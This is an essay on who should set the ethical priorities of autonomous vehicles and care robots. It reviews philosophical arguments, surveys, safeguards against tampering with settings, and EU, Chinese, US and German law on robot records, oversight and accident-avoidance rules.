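In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to the owner's survival. A mandatory setting also treats whoever the state's rule sacrifices merely as a means, and it takes a moral decision away from the individual. He adds that a democratic vote wouldn't help, because a majority can be wrong.

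He thinks that even utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, should worry about the fear such a system could cause. He compares the system to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them to save others with their organs. More people might survive, but everyone would live in fear of being picked. The comparison is imperfect because people in traffic already risk death, and in Gogoll and Müller's example the mandatory setting reduces that risk.

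Bracanović therefore wants cars to have no pre-programmed rules for choosing between lives. A law could forbid such explicit rules, but a car's braking threshold already trades one person's risk against another's inconvenience or danger, as in the pedestrian detector example. The car's priorities would then depend on software that nobody had examined for this purpose.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a compromise in which the state prescribes the default and users keep some control. Since many people never change a default, this could achieve much of what a mandate would without driving away buyers who insist on a choice. But those who do change it may be the people who most want to put themselves first, so the compromise still needs a limit on how much users can change the setting.

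### Resilience and the responsibility gap

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, give two arguments for letting users adjust the settings.

Soltanzadeh and colleagues first argue that any system of people and machines will sometimes fail, however well engineers build it, so it makes sense to decide in advance what to protect when it does. A region prone to bushfires, for example, might decide whether to save homes, wildlife or power stations first. Such a decision ranks values, and people rank them differently. Ethics settings let people enter their ranking before the failure. Adjustable settings also respect the user's autonomy, which the researchers regard as valuable in itself. They argue that the system therefore preserves something important even in a crash, whatever the user chose.

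In traffic, this last step is doubtful, because the setting respects the autonomy of the person in the car but not the pedestrian's. Soltanzadeh and colleagues do allow regulators to exclude racist, sexist and similarly harmful options. They also have milder settings in mind, such as taking the route with the lowest emissions or slowing down to let another car join the road, where letting users choose freely is much easier to defend.

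The second argument concerns the responsibility gap, which arises when someone could have controlled a harmful outcome but nobody can fairly be blamed for it. *Find the Gap* credits Andreas Matthias with first raising this problem for machines that learn. Soltanzadeh and colleagues illustrate it with a town where lightning rarely strikes and the rules don't require lightning rods. If lightning kills people in a building without a rod, a rod would have saved them, but neither the builder nor the officials acted unreasonably. A self-driving car could leave a similar gap if its makers had no duty to consider its ethics. Ethics settings would narrow this gap by giving people control, and therefore duties. Makers would have to provide the settings, and users would have to answer for their choices.

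*Find the Gap* describes a difficulty for this solution called the problem of many hands. So many people help build and run these systems that few of them can answer to the people harmed. A settings menu adds the user to this group and could make it easier for everyone else to pass on the blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are worth keeping.

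Soltanzadeh and colleagues extend their proposal to weapons. The laws of war may allow soldiers to kill an enemy whom they could have disabled with less harm and no extra risk to themselves. A commander could set an autonomous weapon to choose the less harmful option, and would be responsible for that setting. The chain of command makes it fairly clear who decides, which is an advantage over cars. However, settings narrow the gap in responsibility only if the machine reliably follows them. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* discusses a harder case, described by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a weapon that learns from experience deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If the commander had set the weapon to spare them, the setting would show only that the commander wasn't to blame.

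The argument from autonomy is stronger for care robots than in traffic, since the woman's choice about video mainly affects her, but the argument about responsibility is weaker. Suppose the ambulance comes late because her setting kept the camera off. If she understood that a text alert might delay help, she accepted the risk. If she ticked a box on a busy first day, or her memory has since got worse, the company shouldn't be able to use her setting as an excuse. In Soltanzadeh and colleagues' argument, responsibility depends on control, and the company controlled the default, the tolerance and the explanation she got.

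### Who people think should decide

In an early survey, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) questioned people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users don't necessarily represent the US population. In the version published in 2016, which covered six studies, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected them. Most also disapproved of a law requiring cars to make that sacrifice. Gogoll and Müller's argument predicts the gap between what people approve of and what they prefer for themselves, but not their opposition to the remedy of making such cars mandatory.

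The Moral Machine, a website whose results came out in 2018, collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and regions. According to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, most participants preferred to spare humans, more lives and the young. I-Connect007 reports that the preference for the young was stronger in one group of mostly southern countries than in an eastern group. A single worldwide setting would therefore go against the wishes of many people in some places. But the website's visitors had chosen to take part, and their preferences about whom to save don't show who they think should make the rule.

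Researchers analysed 5,111 answers from a nationwide Pew Research Center survey about who should set standards for autonomous vehicles. People favoured companies and developers most, followed by the federal government and then users. Those who planned to use the vehicles wanted users to have a bigger say. The question was about standards in general, so the answers can't show whether people would trust a carmaker to rank their lives against a pedestrian's.

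Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *‘That’s just weird’*. The experts held that humans are ultimately responsible for how autonomous vehicles behave in collisions, and thought that the vehicles' decisions lacked human features such as gut feelings and emotion. Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025) reviews a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, who want the public to decide. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) describes an approach that would combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

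None of these studies surveyed care home residents, and the results for cars may not apply to care homes. A resident could reasonably want the state to decide whom a car endangers but want to decide for herself who sees her in the bath.

### When someone sets a robot to do harm

All of these proposals assume that people will use the settings roughly as intended. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that building ethical robots inevitably makes unethical ones easier to build. A robot must predict what will happen to people and know which outcomes are good for them in order to protect them, and it needs the same knowledge to cheat or hurt them. In the two-button experiment, the helpful robot and the deceitful one differed only in how they scored the same predictions, so anyone who can change the scoring already has most of what a harmful robot requires.

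In a later Robohub article, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield writes that he used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks but is no longer sure. Even with strong governance, he considers the risk of tampering so great that he seriously doubts whether robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

One reply is that a robot can be dangerous without an ethics layer, since a car without one can still run people over. The layer adds danger mainly through the information it holds about people. This matters more for a care robot, which may detect when a resident is lonely or confused and likely to agree to things.

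Leaving the layer out can also put people at risk, because a robot that can't predict harm won't step in to prevent it. If inaction would hurt ten people for every one hurt by tampering, removing the layer would lead to more injuries than keeping it, though nobody has good figures for either.

Designers can also keep the layer but restrict what people can edit. Charisi and colleagues note that when a robot works from explicit principles, each value the customer can set has a clear function. Engineers can then verify that no permitted value violates a more general principle. This protects against a careless or selfish user, but security measures are still needed against someone who replaces the software, and outside inspection is needed against a dishonest maker.

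### Protecting the settings

The main safeguard is a floor, a minimum level of protection that no user can lower. It has to cover more than the order of the rules. Suppose a robot uses the weights from the bathroom case, 1000 for harm and 5 for privacy, and the maker locks the harm weight but lets users change the privacy weight. If someone raises the privacy weight to 500, the robot will accept an extra risk of harm of 0.5 to avoid a privacy breach, instead of 0.005. Locking the harm weight is therefore not enough, and the floor should limit the extra risk itself. It should also cover the fall detector's threshold, since no ranking helps if the robot misses the fall.

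For settings above the floor, different people need different permissions. Charisi and colleagues suggest a fixed policy for decisions where someone could die, and preferences learned from the owner where only autonomy is at stake. In a building with several residents, permissions also have to depend on whom a setting affects. For example, a resident can decide about pictures of herself but not of her neighbour.

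Permissions are useless if the robot can't verify who approved a file. With a digital signature, the person approving the settings uses a secret key to compute a code from the file. The robot has a matching public key, which can check such codes but can't produce them. If anyone later alters even one character, the check fails and the robot rejects the file. The robot must also reject files with an old version number, because otherwise someone could reinstall older, weaker settings that still have a valid signature. A signature shows whose key approved a change, but it doesn't show whether the change was wise. If the staff all share one password, it also doesn't show which of them approved it.

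The record of changes should list who changed what, when and why, with the old and new values. Each entry can include a code computed from the entry before it, so that deleting or rewriting an entry leaves a mismatch with the next one. The people who can change the settings shouldn't be able to edit the record, and an outside body should hold a copy, because someone who controlled the only copy could alter an entry and recompute all the later codes to match.

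If the settings file is damaged, the robot should return to the last valid version for that resident rather than to the factory settings. Those might permit video, and the woman's refusal would be lost without anyone having decided to overrule her. If the robot can't find a valid version, it could keep the camera off, avoid lifting anyone and call a member of staff. Shutting down completely wouldn't be safe, because then it couldn't call anyone.

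Temporary changes should expire unless someone renews them. Otherwise, an exception made for one bad week can last for years because nobody remembers to remove it. The software should apply the temporary change on top of the current settings instead of saving the old ones and restoring them later. If the woman withdrew her consent to something on Tuesday and the robot restored Monday's settings on Friday, her decision would be lost. Like any other change, an expiry should take effect only when the robot can safely act on it.

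### A care home with 30 residents

Suppose the woman moves into a care home where 30 residents share four robots. The home and the robots' maker might agree on these permissions:

| Setting | Who may change it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life comes first | Maker, after repeating the checks | Nobody in the home can change it |
| Extra risk accepted to protect a resident's privacy | Resident | From 0 to 0.005 |
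| Video in a resident's room | Resident | She can withdraw consent at any time |
| Video in corridors | Home, after asking residents | No views into bedrooms or bathrooms |
| Whom the robot helps first | Home | By urgency only |
| How often the robot checks on a resident at night | Resident, or nurse for a short time | A nurse's change ends within 72 hours |

The home should set the rule about whom to help first, for the same reason that Gogoll and Müller want one setting for cars. If residents could each choose "help me first", every one of them would have good reason to. Nobody would gain an advantage, and a resident having a heart attack would have to wait her turn behind one who wanted tea.

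When the woman arrives, she again refuses video, but agrees that if she falls and can't answer sensibly, the nurse on duty may see one picture. A member of staff goes through some examples with her, and they both sign the settings. Her daughter can read the settings, but can't change them without legal authority to act for her mother.

In June, a doctor prescribes a medicine that makes her unsteady, and the nurse wants more frequent checks for a few nights. The record shows:

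```
change         118
room           14
made by        nurse on duty, personal key valid
setting        night checks: every 3 hours -> every hour
reason         new medicine, higher risk of falls
starts         9 June, 20:00
ends           12 June, 08:00
resident told  9 June, 19:40, agreed
```

On the morning of 12 June the checks go back to every three hours. If she is still unsteady, the nurse has to renew the change, which means talking to her again.

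Later the home is short of staff, and the manager tries to turn on video in every bedroom at night. The robots block the change, because only each resident can give that permission, and they record the attempt. The manager can still go round and ask the residents for consent. If 26 of the 30 agree on the same afternoon, every signature may be valid, but an inspector reading the record should ask what the manager told them. Software can't prevent a manager from pressuring residents, but a record can make the pressure easier to notice.

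A stolen staff key would do limited damage too. The thief could change, for up to three days, how often the robots check on people, but couldn't turn on the cameras or move protection of life down the list. The home would need to cancel the key and review every change made with it.

The permissions still leave one difficult case. The woman falls again one night and is confused. The robot is about to send the single picture she agreed to, and she says "no". According to the table, she can withdraw consent at any time, so the robot should keep the camera off. But she gave that consent for a night like this, when she might not be able to judge. Checking who has permission doesn't settle the matter, because she had it both when she agreed and when she refused. The staff should have asked her, when she was thinking clearly, which answer she wanted the robot to follow.

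## What does the law require of robots in factories, homes and public places?

The law limits some of these permissions, so the care home and the robots' maker can't settle them all between themselves. Before signing a contract, the home would want to know whether the maker must disclose the robots' priority ordering, whether the robots must record their decisions, whether people must be able to intervene, and who may change the settings after the sale.

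None of the main laws on robots in the European Union, China or the United States requires a manufacturer to publish how its robot ranks safety, privacy and autonomy. European law covers records, intervention and later changes most fully, but some of it doesn't apply yet. China has voluntary ethics guidelines and is planning mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The United States relies mostly on general safety law.

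### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's main safety law for robots will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can keep selling robots that makers placed on the market under the directive before that date. The regulation covers factory robots and many service robots, but not cars, military and police machines, or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. A robot sold as a household appliance may instead come under the rules for electrical or radio equipment, so the woman's robot could fall under one law in her flat and another in the care home.

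Several requirements apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in the care home clearly qualifies, and one that follows a fixed list of SLEEC rules probably doesn't. It is unclear whether the term covers a robot whose neural network stopped learning before the sale.

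Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an explanation. The duty covers only planned actions, so a robot may have to announce that it is about to lift someone, but it doesn't have to explain afterwards why it sent a text alert. It is also owed only to operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A resident who gives the robot instructions probably counts as an operator, but a visitor who meets it in the corridor doesn't.

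National authorities, unlike the woman and her daughter, have the right to demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check that the machine meets the safety requirements. The maker must keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years.

The regulation also covers a narrow range of harms. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and it requires the maker to assess the hazards that the machine itself may generate. A robot arm that could hit a resident is such a hazard. A fall that the robot played no part in probably isn't, and neither is a picture of the woman on the bathroom floor. The regulation therefore strongly influences how fast a robot may move near people, but has very little influence on how it ranks safety and privacy after a fall.

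#### Records

The European Union requires machines to keep several records where they are relevant to a hazard.

| What the machine must record | Which machines | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in its software, and changes to the software or its configuration | All | None stated |
| Data on interventions, and each version of safety software uploaded after the sale | All | Five years from the upload |
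| Data on how software-based safety systems made their decisions | Self-evolving | One year |

The first row could cover some changes to ethics settings, since these are part of the robot's configuration. It doesn't require the record to include who made the change or why, whereas the care home's record of changes includes both.

The records in the other two rows are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for its request. If a self-evolving robot's arm bruises a resident because its safety system didn't recognise her hand, the regulation requires the robot to have kept data on that decision, but it gives neither her nor the home a way to get the data.

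#### Intervention and later changes

People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe. Machines need a stop control that takes priority over the start controls, and most also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The law therefore ranks a few commands, and no maker or user may reverse that ranking. The emergency stop must not create additional risks, so on a robot that is helping someone out of bed, it can't simply cut the power to the arms.

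The machine's design must prevent both operators and the machine's own learning from changing its settings or rules after the sale in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement is the legal equivalent of the floor in the care home's table of permissions. The home can let residents decide about corridor cameras, but a nurse must not be able to raise the arm's speed beyond what the maker's risk assessment allows.

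Someone who makes a bigger change, known as a substantial modification, can legally become a manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties to assess the robot and declare that it complies. A change is a substantial modification if the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires extra protection. That protection must be either a guard or protective device that requires altering the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough. People who modify their own robot for private use are exempt.

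Here is how the definition would apply to some changes in the care home:

- A resident uses the settings menu to allow one picture after a fall. The maker planned for this, so it isn't a substantial modification.
- A contractor replaces the software so that the robots travel three times as fast, and has to connect new sensors to the braking system to make this safe. This probably is one, and the contractor takes on the maker's duties.
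- A contractor rewrites the rules so that the robots never call for help unless a resident asks. This could cost someone her life, but it doesn't call for a guard or a stronger frame, so it probably isn't one.

The definition suits changes to a robot's moving parts much better than changes to its priorities. The home's contract could fill this gap by forbidding anyone to alter the rules on emergencies without the maker's written agreement.

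### Why machinery left the AI Act's main rules

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law on that product provides for an outside body to assess it. An annex lists these product laws in two sections. The AI Act's duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, while legislators write equivalent duties into the laws in Section B.

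The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Little of the Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machines beyond the rule for classifying it as high-risk, a provision on testing in real-world conditions, and the closing articles.

The European Commission must fill the gap by adding requirements on high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, rules that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

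The list leaves out the AI Act's article on organisations that use high-risk systems. That article requires these organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to assign competent people to oversee the system. A hospital with a high-risk surgical robot will have these duties, but a care home with a high-risk lifting robot may not, unless the Commission adds similar duties or national law requires them.

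The legislators said they made the move because the two laws might overlap, machinery has its own characteristics, and the rules needed simplifying. They also wanted machines to keep a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a maker should in principle need one assessment instead of two, but that this will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

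The European Trade Union Confederation is less confident. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out its objections and describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record to show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. The Confederation objects that machinery will lack AI-specific safeguards until 2028, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them.

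The delay is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the same regulation also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. If the Commission acts on time, the safeguards for machines will apply no later than the duties for those products. All of them will apply a year later than originally planned.

The objection about content is stronger. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their high-risk AI complies. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. This matters most for duties that cost the maker money without increasing sales, such as checking training data for groups of people the system often misses.

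Their forklift also shows how the two laws differ. Under the Machinery Regulation, a new forklift with a self-evolving safety system would have to keep data on its decisions for a year, so a record should exist, but only for the authorities. Under the AI Act, the employer would have had to keep any logs it controlled, and a safety representative would have found it easier to ask the employer for them than to ask a manufacturer or a government office.

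These duties would not apply to many robots under either arrangement. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) concludes from talks with industry that relatively few machines are currently likely to count as high-risk. Software that judges how to respond to a fall might well be a safety component, because it is meant to reduce a danger to someone's health. But to count as high-risk, the robot must also belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides for outside assessment. These categories include self-evolving safety systems that use machine learning, but generally not care robots with a fixed set of rules.

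The memorandum exists because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland. The UK government also plans to align Great Britain's rules with the Machinery Regulation, and will consider what to require of AI as part of that work.

### Robots that keep the AI Act's duties

Some robots remain subject to the AI Act because another product law covers them, and others because of what they do. The Act separately lists sensitive uses, and an AI system with one of those uses can be high-risk whatever machine it is in.

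| Robot | Reason | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | Law on medical devices is still in Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Toy robot with high-risk AI | Law on toys is still in Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot that infers people's emotions from their face or voice | Sensitive use | 2 December 2027 |
| Robot that assigns tasks to workers by their behaviour, or monitors their performance | Sensitive use | 2 December 2027 |

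High-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the maker has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The instructions must explain what the system can do, where it is likely to fail and how people should oversee it. Those people must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system. A maker could meet all these duties without disclosing the full order of a robot's priorities, though it would be hard to explain to a nurse how to oversee the robot's choices without telling her something about those priorities.

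The care robot that opens curtains could fall under these rules because it detects distress from people's voices, which probably counts as recognising emotions. If the robot asked the user instead, the designers could remove the distress detector, which is the main reason for treating the robot as high-risk. The AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

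Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, so a settings menu with tested limits is safer legally as well as technically.

According to the European Union, a model stays exempt from the duties if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before they began and the design hasn't changed significantly since. For example, a maker that first sells a surgical robot model in July 2028 can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting the duties. A hospital that wants the logs therefore needs to know when the model first went on sale, as well as when its own robot was built.

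### Evidence after an injury

Someone injured by a robot may have more success claiming compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

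Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has if the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. For a care robot, this could include the priority ranking, the tolerances and the decision record. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

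If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help people who are injured by robots with learned priorities, since even the maker may not be able to explain those priorities.

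A robot's data may be deleted before an injured person's time to sue runs out. Suppose a self-evolving robot's arm breaks a resident's wrist on 1 March 2028, and the resident knows that day what happened and who made the robot. Under the directive, she normally has three years to sue, until March 2031. Under the Machinery Regulation, the robot's data on that decision has to be kept only until March 2029. If she sues in 2030, the maker may have already deleted the data, and a court can't order a company to disclose data it no longer has. Courts may also have to decide whether they can use data that the regulation reserves "exclusively" for showing compliance to an authority. The home could prevent the loss of the data by copying it as soon as anyone is hurt.

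Manufacturers remain liable for defects they introduce in later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They can also be liable for what a robot learns after the sale, if the learning was under their control. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control, and puts it back on the market or into use, is liable as a manufacturer. For machines, the directive uses the definition of substantial modification from product-safety law, so it probably wouldn't cover the contractor who stopped the robots from calling for help. The family would have to sue the contractor for negligence under national law.

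This directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a picture sent against the woman's wishes would not be enough for a claim. The picture is covered by the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data, which requires a legal basis for processing and sets stricter conditions for health data. One way to meet those conditions is explicit consent, and another is to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent.

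This exception could allow the robot to send a picture of a woman who is too confused to answer, but her clear refusal on an earlier day makes that much less certain. A far better basis for sending it is the permission she gave when she moved into the care home, which covered one picture after a fall. Data protection law also lets her request a copy of her data, which may give her more of the robot's record than machinery law would.

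### China's guidelines and planned standards

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should design robots so that people can intervene and take control to suspend, adjust or end what a robot is doing. The guidelines are voluntary, and Gu (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reports that they are a reference for researchers and research institutions.

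The guidelines are more detailed for highly autonomous robots that keep learning. Developers should define which decisions the robot can make alone, which need human supervision, and when a person has to confirm, according to Legal Daily's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*. The developers of a care robot could require confirmation before it sends a picture. A nurse at another site could confirm within seconds, but if the confused woman herself had to confirm, the robot would be stuck.

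The guidelines also contain a partial ranking. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (Liu, 2026) quotes Li Tao of Nankai University, who explains that the principle of putting people first means human safety prevails when it conflicts with technical efficiency. Few people would disagree, but the harder conflicts in a care home are between safety and a resident's own wishes. According to Gu, the same principle forbids harming human life and protects people's freedom to decide for themselves, so it could be used to support either answer about the picture.

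In the guidelines, traceability is mainly a way to identify who is responsible. Humans bear final responsibility, and developers should keep records throughout development. Liu reports that developers should also repeat and document the risk assessment after a major technical update, an expansion of functions, an increase in autonomy or a change in where the robot is used. This covers more changes than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, because a change can require a new assessment even if it calls for no new guard. But the guidelines address developers, not organisations that later edit a robot's rules, such as care homes.

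China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is considering binding rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026 it published a notice of plans to write nine mandatory standards, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026), with public comment open from 3 to 9 December. Makers don't have to comply with anything yet, and the contents could change a lot before they do. The plan is part of a larger effort that includes a draft guide from August, described in Zhou (2026), *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*. The guide sets a target of at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, with ethics among the subjects.

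One of the nine standards would cover ethical design. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that it would include rules on algorithms, fairness, privacy and tracing responsibility. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots the whole time they are switched on, get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. Most rules on settings in robot law only limit what users can do, but this one would guarantee users a setting they can change themselves.

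Each robot would also have a unique code that nobody can alter. Investigators could use it to find out which company is responsible for a robot, but not which of the robot's rules decided an action. A standard on data recording, one of the other eight in the plan, might help more with that (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). It will be useful for ethical questions only if the drafters ask for records of rejected actions and settings versions as well as sensor data. Stan also reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in keeping the duties light.

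The planned privacy rules could unintentionally decide the case of the fallen woman. Zhou and Zhang report that humanoids would have to protect people's privacy automatically in private settings, and a bathroom is clearly one. If the final text required cameras to stay off there without exception, the standard would put privacy above safety for every resident, including those who had agreed to a picture in an emergency. The drafters could prevent this by adding an exception.

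### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on how robots should rank values. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, including those from robots, although the federal workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots. Companies that sell consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. These duties can make a company fix a dangerous robot, but they don't require it to disclose how the robot ranks values, log the robot's ethical decisions or offer any settings.

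Medical robots face stricter rules. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes to it. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A maker could use such a plan for a limited range of settings. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

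The most explicit American rules on auditing autonomous machines are for weapons. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain the technologies and data sources behind a system. Trained operators must have clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The system must also be protected against tampering and retested when it changes, including through learning.

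On paper, the directive's requirements cover more of a robot's reasoning than the Machinery Regulation does. A list of prohibitions like the one in Arkin's ethical governor would meet them more easily than a learned model would. But the directive is a Department of Defense policy and doesn't bind companies that sell robots to the public. The people who can audit a weapon are on the side that uses it, and the directive gives a civilian whose house is hit no right to see the weapon's rules.

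### BS 8611 and ISO 13482

Standards bodies have also written voluntary guidance for robots. McGinn and colleagues assessed a hospital disinfection robot using one such guide, the British BS 8611, which was first published in 2016 and replaced by a new edition in 2023. Under BS 8611, designers should look for physical hazards and also ethical ones, such as deceiving users, invading their privacy or making them too dependent on the robot, and should reduce the resulting risks. The woman's humiliation at being filmed would count as a harm under BS 8611, but the Machinery Regulation does not cover it. Designers who follow BS 8611 must still decide for themselves how to rank that harm against a late ambulance.

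ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people, or transport them. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally. The 2014 edition treats an autonomous robot's wrong decisions as a hazard, so designers must make them less likely or less harmful. For example, a robot that might mistake a glass door for open space should move slowly enough not to break it. This requirement concerns physical harm, so a robot could meet the standard and still send pictures to the wrong person.

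Voluntary standards can gain legal force. When the EU lists a standard under one of its product laws, authorities presume that products that follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO 13482 had this status under the old machinery directive. A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, which is probably the care home's best option. The care home could require the maker to assess ethical risks under BS 8611 and to meet level 4 for accident investigators under the transparency standard, IEEE 7001.

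The contract should also cover what these standards leave out, by requiring the maker to supply the full ordering with its thresholds and tolerances, list the rejected actions in every decision record, and keep the records of any incident for at least three years. A resident's family could then see those records without first having to persuade a court.

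## What does the law require of self-driving vehicles?

Road law deals with priorities more directly than machinery law does. German and European Union law partly rank these priorities in their conditions for allowing driverless vehicles on public roads. A settings menu there could offer owners only the choices those conditions leave open, however good the case for letting owners choose.

### Germany's ethics commission

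In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, with a former constitutional judge in the chair. Their report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, and five of them bear directly on priorities:

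- **Rule 5:** makers should design vehicles so that dilemmas don't arise in the first place.
- **Rule 7:** human life comes first, so a vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- **Rule 9:** a vehicle may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and may not offset victims against one another. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.
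- **Rule 12:** guidance on programming should be as transparent as possible, and an independent body should review it.

Rule 9 also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting. The commission explains that nobody knows before a journey who the victims will be, so if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

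Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. But where several people are already in imminent danger, it thought it reasonable to save as many as possible. Its members couldn't agree on how far this principle should extend, and recommended further study.

They also had doubts about rule 7, because damage to property can injure people later, for example if a car hits an oil tanker or cuts off a city's electricity. They kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases.

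### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned some of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), applies to vehicles that drive without a driver inside an approved area. Such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that

1. aims to avoid and reduce harm;
2. takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it can't avoid harming one of them, with human life as the highest priority;
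3. does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone's life.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a driverless car that is too close to stop. The car can hit her, probably killing her, or swerve into a row of empty parked cars at a speed that poses no danger to its belted passenger. The car must swerve, however expensive the parked cars are, because her life takes priority over property.

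Suppose the brakes weaken on a hill. The car can steer towards a bus stop where 20 people would each have a 1% risk of dying, or towards one cyclist who would have a 15% risk. Steering towards the cyclist gives fewer expected deaths (0.15 instead of 0.20), but steering towards the bus stop limits each person's risk to 1%. The priority of life doesn't settle this, because lives are at risk either way. Nor does the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, because the number of people isn't a personal characteristic. The duty to reduce harm arguably favours the lower total, but section 1e doesn't define harm that precisely. Two makers could therefore program opposite choices and both declare that their cars comply. In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues designed, the weights on average risk and equality would help determine the choice, but German law doesn't set such weights.

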